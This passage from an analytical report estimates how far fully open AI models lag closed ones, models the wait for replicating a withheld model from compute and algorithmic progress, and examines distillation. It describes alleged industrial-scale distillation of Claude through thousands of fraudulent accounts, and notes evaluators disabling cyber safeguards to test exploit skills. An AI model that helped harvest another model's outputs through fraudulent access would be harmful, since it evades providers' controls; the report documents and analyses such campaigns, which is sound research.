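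140.8 + (47.7 − 33.3) / (53.9 − 33.3) × (151.6 − 140.8) ≈ 148.3.

The first closed model to score at least as high as Nemotron 3 Ultra was GPT-5, which scored 150.0 and was released on 7 August 2025. Grok 4, released a month earlier, fell just short at 147.4. Nemotron 3 Ultra came out 301 days after GPT-5, a lag of 9.9 months.

This estimate is rough because the two indexes include different benchmarks, and two points can't show whether the relationship between them is linear. Few closed models set new records on the scale, so an error of one or two points would change the estimated lag a lot. If Nemotron's true equivalent were 147.2, the first closed model to reach it would be o3, from April 2025, and the lag would be nearly 14 months. If it were 150.3, the first would be Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, and the lag would be 6.5 months.

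K2 Horizon is harder to place. The financial news site 24/7 Wall St. (2026), in *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points*, reported that Artificial Analysis gave the largest model a score of 47 on the day of its release. The same conversion puts it at 148.0, again just below GPT-5, which came out 13 months before K2 Horizon's September launch. Counting from the November paper instead would make the lag 15 months.

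However, Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* gives the same model a score of 31, down from 47 at launch. The index probably changed, since a 16-point drop is too large for a routine retest. The launch-day score may also have used a different edition from Nemotron's June score. If the September edition was harder than the June one, a score of 47 indicates a stronger model than it would have in June, and K2 Horizon's lag was shorter than 13 months.

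The table gives the 2026 estimates alongside Olmo 3. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A standard approximation for pretraining is six operations per token for each parameter in use, so

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining compute | Intelligence Index | Lag behind closed models |
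|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | November 2025 | 32 billion | 5.9 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No comparable score | Not calculable on this scale |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 550 billion, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 47.7 | About 10 months (6.5 to 14) |
| K2 Horizon 375B | September 2026 | 375 billion, 23 billion active | 22 trillion, if it used the shared dataset | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 47, edition uncertain | About 13 months, or less if the index got harder |

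K2 Horizon's token count is conditional because four of the six models share one 22-trillion-token dataset, and the largest model may not be one of those four. The table omits Apertus because its openness score can't be converted into a lag.

Ai2, which developed Olmo 3, calls its reasoning version competitive with Qwen 3, a family of open models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2025, and with DeepSeek R1 Distill, a set of smaller open models trained on R1's outputs and released that January. By those dates, Olmo 3 was seven to ten months behind models that were themselves behind the closed frontier. Interconnects argues that fully open models will stay viable only if they do more than replicate what came out 6 to 12 months earlier, and Olmo 3's lag was still within that range.

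Nemotron 3 Ultra was closer to its open-weight rivals. Its converted score almost matches that of Kimi K2.5, whose weights Moonshot had published about four months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than the figure for Nemotron. The two developers thus got similar results with similar compute, although only Nemotron's developer published its data. This is a single comparison based on a rough conversion, but it suggests that a developer gives up little capability by using data it is willing to publish, and that compute accounts for more of the gap.

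Xing reports that the K2 Horizon models lead or compete with strong open models of similar size on coding and on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. This is the developers' own account, and IFM's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8* takes rivals' scores from Artificial Analysis where it can and otherwise from IFM's own tests. The independent launch-day score does support a large improvement, since it was 30 points above the previous K2 model's. Artificial Analysis' *K2-V2* dates that earlier model to December 2025, so one institute made up most of its deficit in nine months.

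Because so few developers publish everything, the lag also grows whenever one of them is between releases. If nobody published a stronger fully open model in autumn 2026, the best one was still at about GPT-5's level on 1 December, nearly 16 months after GPT-5 came out. A single release could shorten the lag sharply, as Nemotron 4 Super may in 2027.

These lags run until the day a developer publishes a finished model with its weights, but someone who has only the data and code must still train a model. NVIDIA dates Nemotron 3 Ultra's development from December 2025 to April 2026. If it had published the data and code in June but withheld the weights, a replicator with equal hardware and skill, working at the same pace, would have needed up to five months, until about the start of November. The public would not have had to wait for that replica, because the stronger Kimi K2.6 was already available.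 But for a model with no open rival, five months is a reasonable first guess at how long a replicator who can get the chips would need to produce weights from complete data and code.

### How much the open models owe to other models

Ben Cottier's 2022 study of how GPT-3 spread, published by Rethink Priorities, covers a period when replicators had much less open work to build on. Meta took 23 months, from May 2020 to May 2022, to match GPT-3, and the main obstacles were compute and expertise. Some laboratories had overcome both but did not publish weights. DeepMind, for example, announced Gopher in December 2021 and never released it. Gopher was trained with about twice the compute that Epoch AI lists for the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, a successor to GPT-3.

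Nemotron 3 Ultra lagged by less than half of those 23 months. Larger budgets and better chips probably explain much of the improvement. Help from other language models may explain some of it too, and developers could lose part of that help if more companies withheld their weights.

K2 Horizon is the clearest case of training on model-generated text. Xing says that IFM's pipelines produced about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining. If all of them went into the shared dataset of 22 trillion tokens, they make up about 45% of it. IFM has published the pipelines, but rerunning them requires a language model to generate the text, and the quality of that text will depend partly on which models are available.

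According to *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big*, NVIDIA's post-training included distillation from several "teacher" models. Whether other companies publish their weights matters a good deal if a teacher belongs to a rival, but a teacher can also be a specialised model that the developer trained itself. NVIDIA also gives a cutoff of May 2026 for the post-training data, eight months later than for the pretraining data. It could therefore have used text from models released in between, though the dates alone don't show that it did.

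Developers can also use released weights to develop training methods. In November 2024, Ai2 and the University of Washington released Tülu 3 70B, which they made by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1. This let them study post-training at that size without paying to pretrain their own model. If Meta had withheld the Llama weights, they would have needed another base model or a much larger budget.

The effect of further withholding depends on who does it. OpenAI and Anthropic already kept the weights of their strongest models private while Ai2, IFM and NVIDIA were building their fully open models, so the measured lags include the effect of that withholding. A law requiring OpenAI and Anthropic to continue would not by itself lengthen those lags.

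The lag could grow if the companies that now publish weights, such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, stopped doing so. The effect would be gradual, because nobody can recall the weights and synthetic datasets that people have already downloaded. Fully open developers would notice it when building their next models, because the newest outside teacher models available to them would be getting out of date.

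Developers who build from open data and code would still have their own models to learn from. In June 2026, a developer that lost access to Kimi K2.6 could have used Nemotron 3 Ultra as a teacher instead. On the converted scale, Nemotron was about three points weaker than Kimi and roughly level with an open-weight model four months older. The immediate loss would therefore have been a few months, although it could grow if each generation learned from a weaker teacher than it otherwise would have had.

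Published methods would remain available under this kind of withholding. For example, according to IFM's model card, one of its web-browsing tests uses a setting from DeepSeek's technical report, which researchers could still read if DeepSeek stopped releasing weights. The K2 Horizon release could also help measure the dependence on synthetic text. Because IFM published the data and training code, another group could retrain one of the smaller models with human-written text in place of the synthetic tokens and see how far its scores fell. To isolate the effect, the group would have to keep the total amount of text the same.

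## How compute sets the time a replica needs

A replicator with complete data and code, and as many chips as NVIDIA had, might rebuild a model like Nemotron 3 Ultra in about five months. With fewer chips, it first has to wait until it can afford the training run. If it has a tenth of the compute it needs, that wait is between seven months and two years. The range is wide mostly because estimates differ on how fast training is getting cheaper.

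### A formula for the wait

Suppose a withheld model took *C* operations to train and the replicator can afford *B* today. Each year, better methods and data divide the compute needed for the same capability by *a*, the rate of catch-up progress. The replicator's own budget, counted in operations, grows by a factor *b*. After *t* years the job takes *C*/*a*^*t* operations and the replicator can afford *B* × *b*^*t*. The replica becomes affordable when the two are equal, which happens after

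*T* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*a* × *b*) years.

The time a replica needs is the compute gap, measured on a logarithmic scale, divided by the speed at which the gap closes. On that scale a hundredfold gap is only twice as large as a tenfold one, so it takes twice as long to close.

*B* should be the budget of the best-funded developer willing to publish, because everyone can use a model once it is openly released. A budget that stays constant in operations (*b* = 1) shrinks in money, because chips get cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth in compute per dollar at a factor of about 1.5 a year, and the growth in investment in computing hardware at about 2.5. A university that spends the same sum every year therefore has a *b* of about 1.5, while a company whose spending keeps pace with the industry has a *b* of about 3.75 (1.5 × 2.5).

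The formula gives the date on which the replicator has enough compute for the run. Pretraining and post-training take additional time, for which Nemotron's five months is a usable allowance. Adding the full five months may count some time twice, because most estimates of *a* compare the release dates of finished models, which already include the later developer's training time. The full allowance suits a replicator that can't begin until someone publishes the methods, but a company that always has a model in training can leave out much of it.

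### How fast the compute requirement falls

For years the standard value of *a* was about 3. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The study covers only pretraining, so it leaves out what developers have since learned about post-training.

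A newer estimate is about 6. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to put models on one scale, and assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

capability = *k* × ln(compute) + *q*.

Here *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *q* is the quality of a developer's methods and data. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe, so that only the compute varied. Across three generations of Llama models, *k* averaged 0.168. Among frontier models, *q* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

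This estimate ranges from 1 to 50, mainly because *k* depends on just twelve models. Using only the Llama 2 family would give a value of about 4 for *a*, and using only the Llama 3.1 family would give about 20. Ho and colleagues distrust the second figure but found no good reason to drop it.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. For each score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, the paper finds the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line through those models gives *a* for that score, without a statistical model of capability. The median over all scores, for models from 2023 to 2025, is 16. An average weighted towards scores with better data is 57,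 which MIRI rounds to 60.

Results for single scores ranged from 2 to 30,000 a year, so no single result is reliable. Ho and colleagues used a similar approach and got a median of about 10, with a range of 2 to 400, but they considered the result unreliable and put it in an appendix. MIRI responds that the appendix used more models than the main analysis did. The post's overall estimate, which also accounts for earlier studies, is 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

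In the discussion under the full text of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the high figures. The author reran the analysis without them. The average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew that objection. Two other objections remained. Developers are more likely to have tuned later models for the benchmarks, and reasoning models use more compute when they answer, which a count of training compute leaves out. Both would make *a* look too high. Even so, the critic's forecast for the following year implied a 13-fold fall, against the author's 20-fold.

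A separate dataset gives nearly the same spread. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. By January 2023, a model had passed a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The compute needed to pass that score later fell 50-fold among major developers, and about 8,000-fold with small developers included. Over the roughly 26 months from that first pass to the end of the data, those falls average about 6-fold and 60-fold a year.

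Someone working only from public material gets just part of this progress. Mertens and colleagues separate the progress all developers shared from advantages particular to one company, such as better private data or a stronger model to learn from. Shared progress cut the compute needed 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year.

Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 and 2025 studies, gives a best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* of a factor of about 10 a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. That is a sensible central value and easy to use, since every factor of ten in the gap then adds one year on a fixed budget. For a replicator that has public papers, data and code but learns nothing from stronger models, a value of 3.5 to 6 seems safer.

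Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools several studies and gets a still lower estimate of 2.5 times a year. But he is mainly interested in the compute needed to run a model of fixed ability, so his figure is not a substitute for *a*.

### Why catching up is faster than leading

Catch-up progress could run at 16 or 60 times a year, faster than the methods used at the frontier improve, partly because a follower knows that the result is possible and often roughly how to achieve it. A follower can also learn from earlier models through distillation or synthetic text.

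The first model to reach a level is often inefficient. In MIRI's data, Grok 3 was the first model to reach 45 on the Intelligence Index, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less compute. Algorithms did not improve by an order of magnitude in that week. xAI had used more compute than it needed, and any later comparison with Grok 3 includes that excess.

Mertens and colleagues found a similar pattern across companies. Compute accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the top models, while better techniques mattered most for smaller models that reached levels others had already passed. Within a single company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got as much from its compute as one at the 10th percentile would have got from 41 times more.

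*C* is therefore a poor measure of how hard a model is to match. It reflects the compute the owner used, and a replicator doesn't have to repeat the owner's mistakes. The real wait will be shorter than the formula gives if the withheld model's training was unusually wasteful, and longer if it was unusually efficient.

### Two gaps worked through

A leading closed laboratory might have ten times the compute of a well-funded open developer. With *a* = 6 and a fixed budget, the open developer would wait ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years, or about 15 months.

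The larger case is a 500-fold gap between a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations and a replicator that can use only 10²⁴. Ai2 used about 10²⁴ operations to pretrain Olmo 3 32B. The higher figure is an assumption, because the leading laboratories don't publish the compute used for their 2026 models. It is plausible because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations and the compute used to train such models has grown about fivefold a year.

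| Catch-up progress (*a*) | Tenfold gap, fixed budget | 500-fold gap, fixed budget | 500-fold gap, same spending in dollars (*b* = 1.5) | 500-fold gap, spending grows with the industry (*b* = 3.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 a year | 25 months | 5.7 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 years |
| 6 a year | 15 months | 3.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.0 years |
| 16 a year | 10 months | 2.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.5 years |
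| 60 a year | 7 months | 1.5 years | 1.4 years | 1.1 years |

None of these figures includes the training allowance. With five months added, the tenfold gap takes 12 to 30 months.

Budget growth matters most when catch-up progress is slow. If progress is 3-fold a year, a replicator that raises its spending at the industry's rate closes the 500-fold gap three years sooner than it would on a fixed budget. If progress is 60-fold a year, it closes the gap less than five months sooner.

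Errors in *C* have a fairly small effect on the wait. If the withheld model took twice as much compute as outsiders think, the wait grows by 4.6 months at *a* = 6 and by two months at *a* = 60. The choice of *a* matters more, since the fixed-budget wait is almost four times as long at *a* = 3 as at *a* = 60, whatever the gap.

The same arithmetic applies to laws that cover only training runs above a set amount of compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that such a threshold has to come down as training gets more efficient, and cites estimates that efficiency improves by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. If a law applied above 10²⁶ operations, the compute needed to replicate the 5 × 10²⁶ model would fall below the threshold after 18 months at *a* = 3, and after five months at *a* = 60.

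### Checking the formula against real models

The cleanest test compares two Alibaba models, because outsiders can work out the compute of both. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the compute. MIRI calculates in its full post that if the compute needed for a given capability fell 60-fold a year, the expected gap would be 7.1 months. A 16-fold yearly fall would predict about ten months and a 6-fold fall about 15, so this pair supports the high estimates.

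The test conditions were favorable, however, because Alibaba made both models and had no private methods to rediscover. MIRI chose the pair partly because both were near the frontier of efficiency when they came out. The newer model also writes much longer answers, so running it uses up some of the compute saved in training.

Comparing an open model with a closed one is harder. Nemotron 3 Ultra took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations to pretrain and roughly equals GPT-5, which came out 9.9 months earlier. GPT-5 would have taken 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations if *a* were 3, and 1.9 × 10²⁶ if *a* were 60. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's operation count, so the lag fits every estimate of *a* about equally well. The lag does give some reason to doubt the assumption that GPT-5 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, because *a* would then have to be about 190, close to the top of MIRI's interval.

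The fastest catch-up, DeepSeek's R1, came 4.3 months after o1-preview and is the hardest to explain by falling compute requirements alone. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell 10-fold a year, it would have fallen by a factor of only 2.3 in that time. If it fell 60-fold a year, the factor would have been 4.3. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho finds DeepSeek's speed less mysterious given software progress of several times a year, especially if DeepSeek also used distillation.

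### What the formula leaves out

*C* normally covers one pretraining run and leaves out the compute the owner used for reinforcement learning and earlier experiments. MIRI's compute data mostly omit post-training, which was probably under 10% of the total for most models in the dataset but a large amount for some, such as Grok 4. As reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training compute, pretraining compute becomes a worse guide to the total compute a replica needs.

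Experiments are expensive partly because small ones can mislead. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, on methods that look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. Developers need large runs to find out which methods fail this way. A replicator with the published papers can skip many of those runs, so a replica would cost less than the owner's whole research budget but more than the final run alone.

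Progress is also less smooth than a yearly factor suggests. The same Epoch AI essay lists an estimate that the first reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks. At *a* = 10, that one technique is equivalent to a year of progress. Replicators who learn it early get the whole gain at once, while others may wait a long time for something as good.

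The most serious problem is that some improvements help only in large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for a claimed 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed known innovations from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, the innovations they tested accounted for a gain of less than tenfold. Others described in the literature contributed a further factor of less than 10, so the total gain for small training runs was less than 100-fold.

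Most of the missing gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. When they extrapolated to the large training runs of 2023, this change and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88% of the gains they could explain, on a logarithmic scale.

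If the same holds for newer methods, a replicator with 10²⁴ operations faces a lower *a* than one with 10²⁵, and the long waits in the table are too short. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to use them. Capability on a fixed budget then eventually stops rising, so a replicator whose budget never grows may never match the withheld model. The paper adds that developers with fixed compute might find methods that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

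The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most about 10¹⁸ operations and extrapolated by five orders of magnitude. Their result also fits poorly with the 50-fold to 8,000-fold compute savings that Mertens and colleagues found in small models within about two years. The two studies probably measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues mostly varied model design and training methods, and scored models on predicting text. Benchmark scores also reflect better data, post-training and help from stronger models. If so, small replicators owe most of their recent gains to data and other developers' models, and relatively little to new architectures.

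### Why the leaders stay ahead

Cheaper training also helps the owner of the withheld model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect is that a given capability costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a more capable model each year, including for developers with the largest budgets.

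"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" illustrates the access effect with an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year because of better algorithms and cheaper chips. By the time a small developer can afford a capability, the same improvements have usually given the largest investors more advanced ones. In the paper's model, a large investor always reaches a new capability first, followed by a mid-sized company and eventually an individual.

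Pilz and colleagues add that the lead may grow because the largest investors have raised their spending faster than everyone else and increasingly keep their algorithmic advances private. Secrecy matters less where papers and code stay open, but the difference in spending still applies in full.

If the leaders' training compute grows fivefold a year while a replicator spends the same number of dollars each year (*b* = 1.5), the compute gap widens 3.3-fold annually. At *a* = 6, the formula then gives a wait that is 6.6 months longer for each year's new frontier model than for the previous year's. If the replicator's compute also grows fivefold a year, the wait stays the same. The lag of open-weight models has not grown steadily on the scale of 6.6 months a year, so the best-funded open developers have probably matched much of the leaders' compute growth or found other help.

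Pilz and colleagues expect the lead to shrink where performance has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more now improves accuracy very little and latecomers can catch up. Dangerous uses may have no such ceiling, in which case the leaders might use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones. But Pilz and colleagues warn that this may not work in biotechnology, where an attacker may need only a certain level of capability to do great harm, even if defenders have something better. For such a capability, when the replica arrives matters more than how far ahead the leaders are by then.

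## How published methods and model outputs shorten the wait

In the first half of 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by about six months. The compute formula gives a wait of about 15 months for a developer with a tenth of the compute it needs, if the compute required for training falls sixfold each year. Some open developers may have had more compute than that, but they also benefited from closed developers' work. Even when a company keeps its weights private, its rivals learn that the capability is possible, read papers on how to achieve it and hire people who have worked on it. If the company sells access, they can also train on the model's answers.

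Anson Ho asks in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or distilling their models. The tenfold gap is realistic, since in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined.

Ho doubts that poorer laboratories can innovate more than richer ones. Limited resources do lead them to more efficient methods, and DeepSeek has developed several. But testing an idea at scale takes compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Copying and distillation matter more here than invention, because a replicator only has to match an existing model.

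### Proof, papers and people

RoseTTAFold is the best example of copying a model from very little information. A small academic team built it within seven months of the appearance of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Epoch AI recounts that the team knew AlphaFold 2's general design but not its detailed architecture or training methods, which DeepMind published the day RoseTTAFold came out. RoseTTAFold still came close, scoring about 80% on a measure of how well predicted shapes match real ones, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2.

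Both programs took very little compute to train by the standards of current language models. Ho estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10²¹ operations and AlphaFold 2 about twice as many, so compute was not much of an obstacle. It took roughly those seven months to work out the missing methods, and RoseTTAFold still fell short of AlphaFold 2. A team that had the papers from the start would presumably have been faster.

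Reasoning models are a closer comparison. After OpenAI announced o1, several laboratories produced their own within months, some with much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10²⁴ operations and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. Ho also reports hearsay that Anthropic reproduced the technique about two weeks after the announcement, though Anthropic was not short of compute. He suggests that a breakthrough may work like the first four-minute mile, in that other laboratories put serious effort into something once one has shown that it can be done.

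Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, see the same pattern over a longer period. A closed laboratory jumps ahead with a new kind of model, then rivals work out what it did and close the gap. On their benchmarks, it took 8.5 months for an open model to match o1-preview and 4.8 months for one to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the first reliable agent. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era, but this is based on only three eras. They still prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their tests.

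Staff also carry methods when they change jobs, both to and from the leading laboratories. Researchers have left OpenAI for the smaller French company Mistral, and others have left universities for the richest laboratories. Ho gives this as one reason copying can't make up for a tenfold compute gap, since the leaders also copy from everyone else. He adds that a laboratory that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu still use more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so other people's results evidently haven't removed their need to experiment.

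Part of this argument doesn't carry over to withholding. Ho asks whether poorer laboratories can keep up with leaders who are also improving, so a method that helps both sides equally makes no difference. Someone trying to equal one withheld model has a fixed target, so shared improvements still shorten the wait. An engineer at Moonshot made a similar point to Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build Olmo 3. The engineer said it helps to be catching up rather than trying to push the frontier, according to Lambert and Brand's *Open models recap*.

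### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation originally meant training a "student" model to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to every possible next word. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal those probabilities, so outsiders collect the teacher's answers and train the student to predict them. People now call this simpler method distillation too. The most useful answers include the teacher's reasoning, which closed developers usually hide.

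DeepSeek publicly demonstrated distillation by training smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on outputs from R1. The training used about 800,000 examples, or some four billion tokens, far fewer than the trillions used in pretraining. Epoch AI reports the results on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
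|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but barely a third of it on the harder AIME. Ho finds that distilled models needed less pretraining compute to reach a given score, but the saving ranged from several times on GPQA to orders of magnitude on MATH. A saving that varies so much between tests is a poor measure of a model's general ability. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of skills.

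The evidence on broad ability is thinner. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so sixfold is an upper bound on distillation's contribution. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Ho treats as distilled, probably have several times fewer parameters than the originals. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though mini models do worse on tests that depend on recalling facts. Ho tentatively concludes from this that distillation can cut the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

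Under the compute formula, a threefold saving from distillation would shrink a tenfold gap to 3.3-fold and, at a catch-up rate of sixfold a year, cut the wait from 15 months to eight. A fivefold saving would cut it to under five months. But three and five are only possible interpretations of "several", and the calculation probably counts some of the benefit twice, because many of the models behind the sixfold rate had already learned from stronger ones.

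### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It said they had generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, although Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, which targeted coding and tool use, and 3.4 million to Moonshot, which also targeted data analysis and computer vision. It attributed 150,000 to DeepSeek. In some of these, Claude graded answers, and DeepSeek could use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

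Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account data and reports from industry partners. It describes this evidence in its statement but doesn't reproduce it. It also argues that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and that export controls on chips, which it has long supported, are therefore working better than they seem.

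Elon Musk, who runs the rival company xAI, was among the first to reply. Deep News' *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"* quotes him asking how the companies dared to "steal what Anthropic stole from human programmers". Interconnects' *The distillation panic* reports that Musk was later asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, and answered "Partly". Lambert, who wrote that article, calls distillation standard practice in the industry and prefers to describe what the Chinese companies did as abuse of a paid service.

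In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, if each exchange ran to 10,000–25,000 tokens. That would be enough to improve a model meaningfully, since Olmo 3's set of worked examples for post-training had 20 billion. He expects DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect. He doesn't think distillation is crucial to what the Chinese laboratories can do, or that its effect on the lag would be easy to measure.

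"Negligible" may be a little strong for DeepSeek. If its exchanges were as long as Lambert assumes for the others, they totaled between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens, not far short of the four billion used to train the Qwen students. But they were probably shorter, and only some contained the kind of reasoning a student can learn from.

The dispute intensified again in July, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. China's Ministry of Commerce also pointed to the short interval. It said the charge lacked "any actual evidence" and that many American companies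 distil Chinese models, according to the translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert agrees that Fable 5 probably came too late to teach Kimi K3. But the timing doesn't rule out older Claude models, which Anthropic had accused Moonshot of distilling months earlier. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that Kimi K3 identified itself as Claude in a notable share of its answers. This makes it likely that Moonshot trained on text written by Claude, but doesn't show how much that improved Kimi K3.

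In September, three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further than Anthropic had. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies, including Alibaba and Z.ai, calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy, and says it significantly shortens development. Lambert's estimates make "core" hard to accept, at least for DeepSeek, but they cover only the traffic Anthropic detected, while the agencies also cover GPT, Gemini and Grok.

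### What distillation cannot replace

Reinforcement learning is the main reason to doubt the stronger claims. In this stage of training, a model has to learn from its own attempts at a task, so another model's answers can't replace them. Generating these attempts takes most of the compute. A rival could still use a closed model to score them, but Lambert and Brand note that a large run involves tens of millions of attempts. Scoring them all with a model like Fable 5 would be extremely expensive and possibly too slow.

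Distilled answers mostly help before reinforcement learning, by giving a model enough skill for some of its attempts to succeed. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that even this help is optional. DeepSeek's R1 paper describes a version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without starting from another model's examples. It trained less efficiently and behaved somewhat oddly, but it worked. Developers can also pay human experts to write solutions, as American laboratories do. Beren thinks that the harder problem is building varied training environments that a model can't cheat, and that a rival's answers do little to solve it.

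Beren therefore thinks losing access to Claude and GPT wouldn't slow Chinese labs much. He works at Zyphra, which distils other companies' models, and Lambert has done the same for Olmo, so both have a professional interest in distillation staying accepted. Anthropic has an interest in the opposite conclusion. But the technical point about reinforcement learning doesn't depend on trusting either side, and Epoch AI accepts it too.

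Distillation seems most useful when a laboratory enters a field in which it has little data of its own. Lambert thinks it can gain "a few months on a specific domain" this way, much less than the seven months or more in general capability that the formula gives for a threefold cut in compute. His figure is an informed guess and Ho's rests on patchy data, so together they don't settle the question, but Lambert's is safer to use for a laboratory that already has a strong post-training pipeline.

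The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. According to Lambert and Brand, the leading open dataset of worked reasoning still uses answers from QwQ-32B, an old and fairly small model, and many researchers have tried and failed to improve on it with a stronger teacher. Interconnects also notes that NVIDIA distilled its latest Nemotron models largely from Chinese open-weight models. A replicator that loses access to a closed model can use teachers like these instead, and may lose little.

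Distillation might also explain why Kimi K3 was strong on general benchmarks but weak at building exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot trained mostly on Claude's answers about programming, general knowledge and agentic tasks. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so those answers would contain few examples of exploit development. The British and American testers had switched off such safeguards on the American models, so they measured skills that a distiller could hardly have copied.

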